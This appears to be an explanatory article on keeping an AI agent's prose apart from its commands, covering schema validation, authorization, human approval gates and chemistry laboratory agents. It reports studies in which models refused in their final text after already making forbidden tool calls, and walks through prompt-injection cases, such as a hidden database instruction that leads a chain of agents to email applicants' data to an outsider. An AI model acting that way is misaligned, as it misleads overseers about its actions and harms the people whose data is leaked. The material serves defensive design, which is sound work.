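# Keeping an AI agent's text apart from its commands, and human approval before commands run

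## How a model's text becomes an action

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out a task over several steps. It produces two kinds of output. Narrative text is the prose it writes for people, such as explanations, plans and reports. Commands are instructions to other software, which carries them out, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or switching on a heater. Developers must decide how the software will distinguish the two, and which commands must wait for a person's approval or a fixed check before they run. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026), a review from Argonne National Laboratory, gives the cost of experiments and the risk of damaging valuable equipment as reasons to measure how well an agent performs.

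A language model can only produce text. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment, and an instruction for a robot arm is the same kind of character string as any other output. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, reads that output, runs permitted commands and returns the results. Anthropic's *How tool use works* tells developers, "The model never runs anything on its own." Yanguas-Gil notes that the harness also creates the sense of holding a conversation by sending the history back to the model with every new message. The people who write and configure the harness therefore start out with execution authority, the power to determine what runs, but they can give it away by having the harness run whatever the model outputs.

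### One cycle and one wrong number

Take an invented case. A chemist has connected an agent to a hotplate and types a request to warm some ethanol to 60 °C.

1. The harness sends the request to the model, together with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-checkable description of the fields, types and ranges that a command may contain. The hotplate's schema requires a heater number and a target temperature between 20 and 150 °C.
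2. The model puts out a sentence for the chemist, "I will warm the ethanol to 60 °C", and a tool call, which is a structured request with the tool's name and its arguments.
3. The harness parses the output, separating the sentence from the call. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, each call has a block of its own with an identifier, a name and an input object, so nothing needs guessing.
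4. The harness validates the call against the schema.
5. The harness, or the hotplate's own controller, checks authorization: may this agent, working for this chemist, use this heater?
6. If the tool needs approval, the harness stops and waits for the chemist to decide.
7. The harness sends the instruction to the hotplate.
8. The result goes back to the model as more text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces an answer with no call in it.

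OpenAI's *Function calling* and Anthropic each describe this loop in five steps. In both lists, the step after the model makes a call is to run it. Developers have to add authorization and approval themselves.

Now suppose that the sentence to the chemist gives 60 °C, as above, but the call looks like this:

```
{ "name": "set_temperature",
  "arguments": { "heater": 2, "target_c": 90 } }
```

The call parses, and it passes validation because 90 lies between 20 and 150, a range chosen for the hotplate without considering ethanol. The agent also has permission to use heater 2, so without an approval step, the plate heats to 90 °C. Ethanol boils at 78 °C and has a flash point of 13 °C, according to the safety summary in Stanford's *Ethanol*, so an open flask would release flammable vapour beside a hot surface as the ethanol boiled. In a sealed vessel, the ethanol vapour alone would reach a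 pressure of about one and a half atmospheres.

A chemist who reads only the chat sees 60 and has no reason to object, but one who sees the arguments could catch the error if they read the number and remember the boiling point.

Better validation would help up to a point. If the call had to name the liquid, the harness could look up the boiling point and refuse 90. It would still accept 75, which the chemist didn't agree to either, because a schema check examines only the call, not the sentence. Confusion over units could also cause errors. *Ethyl alcohol*, from NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety, lists the boiling point as 173 °F. An agent working in Fahrenheit might send 150, meaning a harmless 66 °C. A field labelled only "temperature" would accept that number, and the hotplate would start heating to 150 °C.

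*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, a 2026 paper, treats this mistake as a separate class, in which the agent selects the correct tool but fills in incorrect or ungrounded parameters. Yanguas-Gil reports a test in which nine models wrote calls for a real reactor that grows thin films layer by layer. Given a direct instruction, such as ten cycles of two named chemicals, the models averaged 0.96 out of 1. When the user named only the film and the model had to work out the chemicals and reactor channels, the average fell to 0.82, though the best model still scored 0.96. The scoring counted both malformed calls and well-formed calls with the wrong channels as failures, and the second kind would pass a schema check.

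The evidence that a model's text can openly contradict its tool call comes from tests with harmful requests. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models mock tools and prompts designed to elicit forbidden actions, such as pulling patient records. All six sometimes refused in their final text after making the forbidden call. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the model to verify authorization before calling any tool. *Lumen-bench* (2026) examined 16,822 cases in which a model made a substantive call and found that 8.57% paired a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection, so an auditor who read only the text would have classified them as safe. The share was about half for Llama-4-Scout and under 1% for Ministral-8B.

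Neither figure measures how often a model accidentally changes 60 to 90. Such errors are probably much rarer in a good current model, but a laboratory that runs thousands of calls should expect a few.

### Prose, tool calls and code

A harness could skip the structured call and search the model's prose for commands, but it may pick the wrong one. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compared the conclusions that agents stated with the actions they took. When a parser searched the free text for the conclusion, 26.4% of decisions by Anthropic's Haiku and 22.0% by Google's Flash-Lite seemed to contradict the action. Reading an explicit decision tag instead cut the apparent rate by roughly a factor of ten. Most of the apparent contradictions came from the parser, because the prose mentioned several options and a rule that took the last match often took the wrong one. Given the sentence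 "60 should do, though 90 would be faster", such a parser could set a hotplate to 90 °C. Anthropic's rule of thumb for developers is that a decision they find themselves extracting from prose by pattern-matching should have been a tool call.

Tool calls remove this ambiguity, and a careful schema also prevents some errors. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls adhere to the schema, and advises developers to design fields so that invalid calls can't be expressed. For example, a light switch with separate "on" and "off" fields permits a call that sets both. Strict mode would guarantee that the hotplate receives a number, but not that the number is the right one.

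Many tools now come with their own schemas. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that lets agents discover and call tools offered by other software. The agent's side requests a list of tools, receives each one's name and input schema, and sends calls in a fixed format. A hotplate maker can write one interface that any compatible agent can use. When a value is out of range, MCP has the server return an error so the model can correct the call and try again. This is convenient, but a model whose setting of 160 is rejected may retry with 150, which is within the allowed range but still too hot for the ethanol.

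In the third channel, the model writes a program. Code is also structured, in that a computer can check whether it is valid Python, but its effects are much harder to bound. A script might read a thermometer, add 30 to the reading and send the sum to the hotplate. If the thermometer reads 60, the script sets the plate to 90, a number that appears nowhere in the code. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test environment that supports both channels, describes structured calls as easy to parse and audit but cumbersome for complex workflows, and free-form code as harder to parse and audit but better suited to those workflows. The two channels can also overlap. OpenAI documents a "custom tool" whose only input is a string of Python, so the model sends a tool call with a name and an argument, but a reviewer has to assess that argument as a program.

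Developers have good reasons to choose code anyway. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared code with conventional calls in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, across 14 models and 309 tasks. Code matched or beat JSON in 11 of the 14 models, and it led by 18.8 percentage points on chains of twelve or more dependent calls. Three older models did far worse with code, mostly because they got the line breaks wrong. The test functions were dummies that contacted no outside service, so the results measure accuracy but not safety. Code can also reduce the amount of text a model needs to read about its tools. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) describes a system in which the model writes JavaScript against a catalogue of 1,833 tools. Telling the model what is available takes about 1,000 tokens (fragments of text), compared with 142,000 if every tool's schema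 is included.

Dunkel acknowledges that code is harder to check than ordinary calls. Software can inspect, validate and approve each call before it runs, but inspecting code means analysing a program, and approval screens that expect one operation at a time no longer fit. Dunkel's remedy is to check permissions on each basic operation inside the script, so that a script labelled as read-only still needs permission for a destructive step. This restores much of the control, as long as the script has no other route to the equipment. The system confines scripts to a sandbox to block other routes, but Dunkel does not claim to have proved that the sandbox would hold against hostile code.

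Laboratories have built agents both ways. In Yanguas-Gil's survey, the agent for an atomic force microscope runs Python that the model has written, while the one for the film reactor outputs JSON that software translates into a specific call.

### Validation, authorization and approval

People often confuse validation, authorization and approval, and the 90 °C call shows how they differ. Validation checks that a command is well formed and within set limits, and the call passes. Authorization decides whether a command or class of commands has permission to run. The call passes that too, since the chemist's agent may use heater 2. If the heater belonged to another group, even a valid call for 40 °C should fail authorization. An approval gate stops execution until a person decides. Approval is one way of authorizing a command, and it is the only one of the three checks in which someone might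 consider whether ethanol should be heated to 90 °C.

A rule that authorizes commands should not depend on the model behaving well. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the software-security organization OWASP, advises developers to put authorization in the downstream systems "rather than relying on an LLM to decide". It also warns against open-ended tools. An agent that only needs to write a file should get a tool for writing files, because a tool that runs any system command can do far more. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that excessive agency ranks third in OWASP's 2026 list of risks. Cartagena and Teixeira provide some evidence for OWASP's advice. Changing the wording of the instructions shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the least affected model and 57 in the most affected. When an outside rule blocked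 forbidden calls, the models still attempted them just as often.

MCP requires some checks and strongly recommends others. Servers "must" validate all inputs and implement access controls. Applications "should" keep a person in the loop who can deny a call, and "should" show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. Because "should" is a recommendation in a technical standard, software can conform to MCP without ever asking a person to approve a call.

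### What a person can approve

The smallest unit of approval is a single call. The reviewer sees the call's actual arguments, but a long experiment may produce hundreds of approval requests, and the reviewer becomes less attentive as they accumulate (approval fatigue).

Instead of approving each command, a person can approve a whole plan at once, such as warming the ethanol to 60 °C, holding it there for twenty minutes and filtering it. But if the plan is only narrative text, approving it doesn't restrict the calls that follow, and the agent can still send a command to heat the ethanol to 90 °C. Schema-gated workflows, one proposal for separating conversation from execution, address this by putting the plan in a form that software can check.

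The third option is to approve limits for a series of calls, such as allowing only this heater, a maximum of 65 °C and at most ten runs. The harness then enforces the limits on every call, so the 90 °C call fails even if nobody is watching. Existing products already offer parts of this. For example, the toolkit in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lets developers control an agent's tools, permissions and spending. Limits only help if they are chosen carefully, though, and a cap of 150 °C would have allowed the 90 °C call.

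Approval of single calls is the most common form in ordinary software, and *Human-in-the-loop* shows how a product from the French AI company Mistral implements it. The developer lists the tools that need consent in the `requires_confirmation` setting. When the model produces a call to one of them, the conversation stops before the tool runs, and the service returns the call with its name, its arguments and the status "pending". The application sends back the call's identifier with either "allow", which runs the tool, or "deny", in which case the model answers without the result. Several calls can be pending at once, and the application may send its decisions one by one or all together.

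The setting applies to a whole tool, whatever values it is given, so the chemist could not require approval for warming to 140 °C without also requiring it for warming to 30 °C. Mistral also allows the decision to come from "a user or your system", so the setting guarantees a pause, but software may make the decision instead of a person.

The developer also decides what the person sees. AI SDK's *Human-in-the-Loop with Next.js*, a recipe for web applications, first builds a prompt that asks a plain question with Yes and No buttons. A later version shows the tool's name and its exact arguments. For the hotplate, the first style could easily produce "Warm the ethanol?", and the chemist would say yes without seeing the 90, which the second style would display. In either version, a refusal goes back to the model as an error, and the model can continue the task, perhaps with another call.

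## Proposals for separating conversation from execution

Approving an agent's plan protects a laboratory only if software can make the agent follow it. In *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026) propose schema-gated orchestration as a way to do this in scientific work. Most of the team work at Intellegens, a machine-learning software company in Cambridge, England.

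One proposal distinguishes conversational authority from execution authority. Conversational authority covers interpreting a request, asking questions, and proposing and explaining actions, and the model can have all of it. Who holds execution authority in an existing system depends on the last thing the machine accepts as its instructions. If that is a script the model has just written, the model holds execution authority. If it is a command that must pass a fixed specification, the authority lies with the specification, and so with the people who wrote it.

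In the schema-gated systems that Strickland and colleagues propose, nothing runs until the complete workflow validates, including the links between its steps, and the model has no other way to act. Many products have schemas but also let the model act in other ways, and Strickland and colleagues call these "schema-described".

In the paper's example of designing an alloy, the workflow loads a dataset, trains a statistical model on some of its columns, and uses that model to search for promising compositions. Each call can be valid even if the workflow as a whole makes no sense. The training step may name a column that the dataset lacks, or the search may rely on a property that the statistical model wasn't trained to predict. Checking calls one at a time misses both errors, but checking the whole workflow finds them before the first step runs. This would matter even more in a laboratory,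 where an experiment that fails halfway may already have used up the sample.

The design has three operating principles:

- **Clarification before execution.** A missing or badly typed value stops the run and becomes a question to the user.
- **Constrained plan–act orchestration.** The model can reason and talk freely while planning, but when it acts it can only submit commands for validation.
- **Tool-to-workflow-level gating.** The checks extend from single calls to the whole sequence, as in the alloy example.

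In the paper's sample dialogue, a user asks for a superalloy with little chromium. The model searches a registry of approved workflows, and the user picks one. The model then collects the values the workflow needs, and software checks their types, ranges and consistency before anything runs. When the user later wants to test the statistical model differently, one value changes and the software checks the workflow again. The two runs differ in only one recorded setting, so the user can compare them directly. During the session, the model can choose a workflow and fill it in, but it can't build a new one.

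### The evidence for schema gates

Strickland and colleagues interviewed 18 experts from ten industrial organizations, counting one independent consultant as an organization. The experts wanted to describe goals in ordinary language and change direction quickly, but they also wanted results they could repeat and trace. One chemistry team contrasted "playing with a chatbot" with the science its organization relies on.

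The team also counted themes by searching the transcripts for fixed text patterns. Themes it grouped under determinism came up 527 times, and themes under flexibility 300 times. This is weaker evidence of demand for determinism than it appears, because none of the six themes in that group is repeatability itself. Of the 527 mentions, 191 concern connections to existing software, such as databases, which someone can want without wanting a strict gate, and 112 concern automating repetitive work. Human oversight, which includes approving or reversing steps, came up 44 times, in interviews with nine of the ten organizations.

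The sample is narrow too. Intellegens recruited the interviewees through its customer relationships, and six of the 18 worked for one food-ingredients company. The authors call it a convenience sample and warn that it may over-represent companies that already use machine learning.

Their other evidence is a review of 20 existing systems, each scored from 1 to 5 on two scales. Execution determinism measures how strictly a system checks commands before they run and whether it keeps a replayable record. Conversational flexibility measures how directly ordinary language determines what happens. ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the systems in five separate sessions. Agreement was 0.80 for determinism and 0.98 for flexibility, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

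The scores show a trade-off between determinism and flexibility. GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, typically got 2 for determinism and 5 for flexibility. Snakemake, which runs scientific workflows from written specifications, got 5 for determinism and 1 for flexibility. Only two systems averaged at least 3.5 on both scales: OpenAI's tool calling and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which both require every tool call to match a schema. Strickland and colleagues argue that the trade-off arises because existing systems combine the two kinds of authority, and that separating them could give users both more determinism and more flexibility.

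The scoring rules account for part of this pattern. A system earns 5 for flexibility only if language drives its actions "with minimal structural constraint", so no system with a strict gate can get full marks on both scales. The paper acknowledges that the trade-off is partly structural.

High agreement between the models also doesn't show that the scores are correct, since all three used the same rules and could make the same mistakes. The researchers confirmed the typical scores themselves, but no outside panel of experts scored the systems for comparison, so their suggestion that models could replace such panels remains untested. The disagreements are also large enough to matter. Every ChatGPT session gave the workflow program Nextflow 3 for determinism, while four of the five Claude sessions gave it 5. Four of the five Gemini sessions gave LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents,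 4 for determinism and 5 for flexibility. Those scores would place LangChain with the two systems that did well on both.

The team has not tested the architecture, which is the biggest gap. They were still building a prototype when they published, and their list of what they would need to measure includes how often the registry lacks a needed tool and how many tasks users complete. The two high-scoring products check individual calls, so even a perfect review of them couldn't show that checking whole workflows works well. Evidence about instruments has to come from other systems, such as those at Toronto and Duke described later.

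### Fixed tools in place of generated code

Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026), in *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, have put a similar idea into daily use at a research centre in Crete. In what they call typed mediation, the model picks a tool and fills in the parameters instead of writing analysis code, and the tool runs a fixed procedure.

The main case is photoluminescence, in which researchers shine light on a material and record the light it emits. A doctoral student needed about two weeks to analyse one set of these measurements by hand. The developers asked her thirty questions about how she worked, and seven of her answers contradicted assumptions in the tool they had already built. For example, they had assumed the wrong shape for the peaks, and had rejected fits with a quality score below 0.95, while she accepted anything above about 0.90. She had never written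 these details down. The corrected tool does the analysis in minutes, and its main result agrees with hers to within 0.02.

The argument for repeatability is short. Write the result as

R = T(D, x)

where D is the data, x is the set of parameters that the model chooses, and T is the tool. If D and x stay the same, so does R. A model that writes its own code effectively creates a new T each time, so the method can change even when the data and the request do not.

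To test this, Adamidis and colleagues gave the same data and the same request to their own system and three commercial ones, four times each. The systems had to estimate an exponent describing how the emitted light's brightness grows with laser power.

| | Fixed tool | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid runs | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Exponent | 1.025 | 0.899–1.000 | 1.001–1.025 | none valid |
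| Spread in peak intensity | under 0.01% | 54.8% | 30.1% | none valid |
| Average time per run | 34 s | 4 min 21 s | 5 min 15 s | 1 min 50 s |

GPT-5.5 found one peak in its first run and two in the others, and it changed how it subtracted the background. Claude always found one peak, though usually the wrong one. Gemini missed a unit conversion every time.

The comparison favours the fixed tool because it contained the student's own method, while the commercial systems had to infer it from a plain-language request. A researcher could also have one of these models write a script, correct it once and then rerun the saved script, which should be about as repeatable as the tool. Adamidis and colleagues didn't test that. They used only one dataset, and stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested. Within those limits, their result shows that a fixed procedure gives repeatable answers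 and that asking a model to devise a new one each time may not.

Repeatable answers can also be wrong. If the developers had kept their original assumptions, the tool would have repeated the same mistakes on every run and would have looked more trustworthy than a chatbot whose answers kept changing.

Other teams have built on the same principle. *ChatSpatial*, a 2026 platform for studying gene activity across tissue, has the model choose from more than 60 analysis methods with validated schemas. Its developers used it to recover key findings from two published studies. In *From Research Question to Scientific Workflow* (2026), the model only works out what the researcher wants, and ordinary software then builds the workflow. Identical intents therefore produce identical workflows, but the model could still interpret a repeated request differently.

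All these designs leave the model some freedom. Adamidis and colleagues warn that a model whose tool returns an error will try another way to finish, and may return a plausible but incorrect result. They give it written guidance on what to do when a tool fails, but it may not follow it. Their schema is stricter, because it rejects any call with the wrong field names. All the designs were also tested on data analysis, where a researcher who spots a mistake can run the analysis again, whereas a chemist can't recover a sample that an instrument has ruined.

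### Instructions hidden in documents

Schemas do little against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a PDF. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's text in the same stream and may follow either. A command that results from an attack can still fit the schema.

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison suggested splitting the work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and decides which tools to call. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's answers by name and never receives their contents. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes a flaw that researchers later found in this scheme. If a user asks the agent to send Bob a document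 and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can replace the address with their own. The agent then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this flaw. The privileged model writes the whole plan as a short program before anything reads the untrusted text. A special interpreter then runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. Here is an invented laboratory version:

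```
protocol = read_file("supplier_protocol.pdf")
volume = ask_quarantined_model("Find the volume to add, in ml", protocol)
dispense(pump=1, volume_ml=volume)
```

The interpreter marks the PDF as untrusted, and the volume too, because it came from the PDF. Before the pump runs, the interpreter applies the policy the laboratory has written, which might require a person to approve any volume from an untrusted source.

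A hidden line in the PDF telling the agent to empty pump 2 would have no effect, because the plan has no such step and the model that wrote it never sees the PDF. One that changed 5 ml to 50 ml could still work if the laboratory had no policy on volumes. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, an attack on the quarantined model can only alter the value of a variable, and CaMeL relies on policies to catch that. The value might be an email address for an office assistant or a dose for a laboratory, where a misprint in the PDF would do the same damage as an attack.

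CaMeL is one form of information-flow control, which the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes as governing what data may influence, and whom it may reach, once a program has access to it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents another, FIDES, built at Microsoft. FIDES gives every piece of data one label for whether it is trusted and another for who may read it. Anything made partly from untrusted data becomes untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. For example, if Ann, Bob and Cem may read one file and Bob, Cem and Dee may read another, only Bob and Cem may read a summary of both. Before a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, FIDES can require that only trusted data influenced the decision. Before sending data out, it can require that every recipient has permission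 to read it.

Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planning model open an untrusted document, but FIDES then treats everything the model decides as untrusted. The planning model can avoid this by having a quarantined model answer a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no is too short to carry a hidden instruction, though an attacker might still cause a wrong answer.

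Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, travel, banking and workplace chat. An unprotected agent using GPT-4o carried out the attacker's instructions 152 times. With FIDES, the agent did so 21 times when the policies were off and never when they were on. But FIDES also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking, from 98.8% to 52.5% for banking tasks and from 75% to 59% for office tasks. A stronger model, o1, recovered some of the loss, and today's models would probably recover more.

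Many of the banking failures occurred because the tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent. Laboratory agents would often have the same problem, because following written protocols is a large part of laboratory work.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting a person endorse a document once, after which the agent can act on it without asking about each step. In the paper's example, an email lists ten jobs, and one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This makes the endorsement more important, since a chemist who endorses a protocol after skimming it has in effect approved every command that follows from it.

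Information-flow control can also reduce the total number of approvals. Kolluri and colleagues compared an agent that asks before every consequential action with agents that ask only when an action fails a policy check. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, the number of requests across all completed AgentDojo tasks fell from about 48 to 32 with basic checks and 19 with FIDES, while the agents completed a similar share of tasks. The researchers used no human participants and assumed that a person would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack, so the results don't measure how well people would judge the requests.

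### What these defences guarantee

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, state CaMeL's main guarantee, which is that the agent can only follow a plan derived from the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but it can't add a new one. This holds however persuasive the hidden text is. Training models to ignore suspicious instructions has not achieved the same guarantee.

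The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL trusts whatever the user types, so it gives no protection when an attacker tricks the user into pasting in a malicious request. Someone also has to write and maintain a policy for each tool, which becomes a large job with hundreds of tools. And CaMeL doesn't inspect the text it shows to people, so an agent that summarizes a document may repeat a hidden instruction to its reader, who may then act on it. Approval gates have the same problem if reviewers rely on the agent's summary of what they are approving.

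The guarantee for one agent also doesn't extend to a chain of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. They had hidden in the database an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both treated the instruction as data. But the agent in charge put the summary into its request to the third agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user. The third agent wrote a new plan that included emailing the outsider.

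Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with separate channels. The last improvement matters more than its size suggests, because the job-application example shows what an attacker who targets the handover can do. A laboratory that has one agent plan experiments and another run the instruments would have the same kind of handover.

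None of these proposals protects against the model's own mistakes. Kolluri and colleagues say that information-flow control can replace human approval for security purposes but not in general, because the model may still misunderstand the task. The agent that set the ethanol to 90 °C was acting on a trusted chemist's request, so these checks would have let the command through.

### Separating the persona from the work

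*Persona-Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) proposes a different division for companies that often adjust how an agent presents itself. It puts the agent's persona (its instructions, tone and self-presentation) in one part of the system and the work that auditors need to trace in another, with a controlled bridge between them. Xi cites earlier research on robots in which persona prompts written for dialogue changed decisions about safe navigation.

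Xi tested the separation on a coding agent with five models, running each five times. Switching the persona from one programming style to another did not change the sequence of steps, the approval decisions or the structure of the records in any of the 25 runs. When Xi deliberately connected the persona to the procedure and added an instruction to the persona to skip the test step, the sequence changed in all 25 runs.

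Xi calls the first result a check on the construction rather than a discovery, because the persona had no way to change the steps. The test also didn't compare the design with an ordinary agent's. The persona could still change the code that the model wrote within a step, and that code took on the new style every time. In a laboratory, this kind of separation could stop a change of tone from removing a safety check, but not from influencing a value that the model fills in.

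### What a valid command leaves undecided

A good gate can verify that every command is valid and that each step is compatible with the next. It can record which version of which workflow ran, with what settings, and, if the system tracks data as CaMeL does, where each setting came from. It also gives the reviewer something fixed to examine, unlike a plan written in prose.

Strickland and colleagues write that once commands take this form, approval gates "become trivial", since there is always something definite to inspect. Deciding whether to approve a command isn't trivial, though adding the gate to the software may be. They acknowledge elsewhere that schemas can't ensure an analysis is scientifically appropriate, and that an approved tool may itself be dangerous.

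Strict schemas may block exploratory work, because a registry contains procedures people have already worked out, and research often needs new ones. Strickland and colleagues concede that frontier research may lack coverage "precisely where flexibility matters most", and Adamidis and colleagues say their approach helps less when a researcher hasn't settled on a procedure. Rigid tools may also make capable models less useful, since most of the models Patel and colleagues tested did at least as well when they could write code.

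Strickland and colleagues reply that much exploration consists of varying familiar steps. One of their interviewees, from a materials company, estimated that about three-quarters of formulation work recombines known components with small changes, and a schema can easily allow for that. When the schema lacks something, a model could draft a new one, which would have to pass the same checks as one a person wrote. They leave open whether a system could also run freely generated code in a sandbox without weakening its guarantees.

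For data analysis, a sandbox with no connection to any instrument seems reasonable. The researcher can let the model try anything there and turn a procedure into a fixed tool once it works, much as the developers in Crete did with the student's method.

Commands to laboratory instruments are harder to check. A new experiment usually combines old operations, such as heating, stirring and dispensing, so schemas for those operations still allow new sequences. But the more freely an agent can combine them, the less the workflow check can catch. The check can confirm that the flask is in place before the pump runs, but it has no rule for whether two liquids should be mixed at a given temperature if nobody has tried it before. A chemist has to judge that from the proposed sequence.

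## How chemistry agents have turned language into laboratory work

Language-model agents have operated chemistry equipment since 2023. The published systems differ mainly in the model's final output before a machine moves. In some it is a program, and in others it is a list of steps that ordinary software converts into machine commands. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, caution against crediting the model with everything such a system achieves. The planning software, robot controllers and instruments also contribute, and only an ablation, in which researchers remove one part and measure the difference, can show how much each part matters.

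### The first systems, 2023–2024

Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, describe Coscientist, an agent from Carnegie Mellon University that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Its planner had four commands:

- **GOOGLE** passed a question to a second model, which searched the web.
- **DOCUMENTATION** retrieved and summarized pages from instrument manuals.
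- **PYTHON** ran calculations.
- **EXPERIMENT** sent code to a laboratory instrument, or gave a person a written procedure to carry out by hand.

The model had only four commands, but two of them accepted whole programs. The team ran the PYTHON code in an isolated container to protect the user's computer from unexpected actions. The EXPERIMENT code had to reach the hardware to work, so isolation could not protect the laboratory bench in the same way. In Strickland and colleagues' terms, the model held much of the execution authority, because the instrument ran a script the model had just written.

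In the main test, Coscientist had to carry out two standard reactions that join carbon fragments, the Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings. It had a plate of stock solutions, a pipetting robot called the Opentrons OT-2, and a heater-shaker released after GPT-4's training data ended. It looked up the reaction conditions, chose the reagents, calculated the volumes and wrote the robot's program. The first version used the wrong name for a heater-shaker function. The planner consulted the manual and corrected the name, and the program then ran. Chemical analysis found both intended products.

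Software catches a wrong function name because it can't run the line, but it would have run a line with a wrong temperature. Coscientist also wrote code for Emerald Cloud Lab, a company that runs experiments remotely for customers. That code ran successfully too, but the instrument injected an air bubble along with the caffeine sample. Boiko and colleagues conclude that cloud laboratories need automated quality control, since checking the code could not have revealed the bubble.

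ChemCrow, which appeared at about the same time, gave GPT-4 a set of 18 tools (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*). The model wrote its reasoning, then the keyword "Action" with a tool's name, then "Action Input" with the input. The model then paused while software tried to run the tool. One tool could start a synthesis on RoboRXN, IBM's cloud-connected chemistry robot, and ChemCrow used it to make the insect repellent DEET and three known catalysts. Bran and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the same tools could probably have got the same result by using them one at a time.

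RoboRXN validates a procedure before running it and reports problems such as "not enough solvent". ChemCrow revised its procedures until they passed. Bran and colleagues present this as removing the need for a person to fix the procedures. But adding solvent also dilutes the reaction, so the model was making a chemical decision to satisfy an equipment check.

ChemCrow had several safety checks, and only some of them were compulsory:

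| Check | What triggers it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled chemicals | Automatic when a user requests a synthesis method or its execution | Stops the agent if the molecule is on lists of chemical weapons and their precursors; warns if it resembles one |
| Explosives | Automatic when a user requests a synthesis method | Gives a warning or error if a chemical database rates the molecule as explosive |
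| Safety summary | The model calls it; written instructions tell the model to check safety information | Summarizes hazards, and GPT-4 may fill gaps if it says so |
| Permission to launch | Part of the tool that runs syntheses | Asks the user before the synthesis starts |
| Question to a person | The model calls it when unsure or when instructed to ask | Returns the person's answer |

Both automatic lookups depend on the identity of a molecule, so they would miss a harmless product made at an unsafe temperature. Ethanol heated to 90 °C, for example, would pass both. The permission request was the compulsory step at which a person could have caught such a mistake, but the four successful syntheses don't show how well users judge those requests. Researchers now use hazard benchmarks to test whether agents recognize dangerous experiments.

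### Procedures in a restricted language

Another way to limit a model is to have it write in a language that can only describe chemistry. The best-known example is the Chemical Description Language, or XDL, developed for the Chemputer, a modular synthesis robot from Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow. *Reaction blueprints and logical control flow for parallelized chiral synthesis* places XDL one level above the low-level commands that control a particular machine. Here is the ethanol task from earlier in simplified XDL:

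```
<Hardware>
  <Component id="flask" type="reactor"/>
</Hardware>
<Reagents>
  <Reagent name="ethanol"/>
</Reagents>
<Procedure>
  <Add vessel="flask" reagent="ethanol" volume="50 mL"/>
  <HeatChill vessel="flask" temp="60 °C" time="20 min"/>
</Procedure>
```

A separate file describes how a particular robot's parts connect, so the procedure doesn't need to mention pumps or valves. Software matches "flask" to a real vessel and works out how to move the liquid there. Another laboratory can run the same procedure on different equipment by supplying its own file. The procedure also gives a unit for each quantity, which prevents the Fahrenheit confusion described earlier.

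CLAIRify, a system that Yoshikawa and colleagues published in 2023, uses XDL's strict rules to correct the model's output. The model translates an ordinary instruction into XDL, and a checking program looks for violations. If the procedure adds water but the reagent list contains only ethanol, for example, the checker reports the missing entry. CLAIRify returns the error to the model, which rewrites the program, and the loop repeats until the program is valid.

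A valid program can still leave out half the experiment. Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin (2026), in *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation*, report that when they relied on syntax errors alone, a substantial share of translations still had errors or missing steps. Their own system reads a chemistry paper, extracts the procedures, translates them into XDL and runs them on a robot. It uses GPT-4o for the translation and puts each program through three checks:

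1. A parser looks for syntax errors, unclear units, and missing reagents or hardware.
2. A "critique agent", which is GPT-4o with different instructions, compares the program with the original text and looks for missing or misordered steps.
3. A simulation of the particular robot looks for commands it can't carry out, such as temperatures or stirring speeds outside its range.

Any errors go back to the translating model, for up to six rounds. Of 150 procedures, 149 became valid XDL and 142 passed all three checks, so the later checks rejected seven programs that a syntax checker would have accepted. Pagel and colleagues acknowledge that passing all three doesn't prove a program is right, partly because the critique agent can make mistakes.

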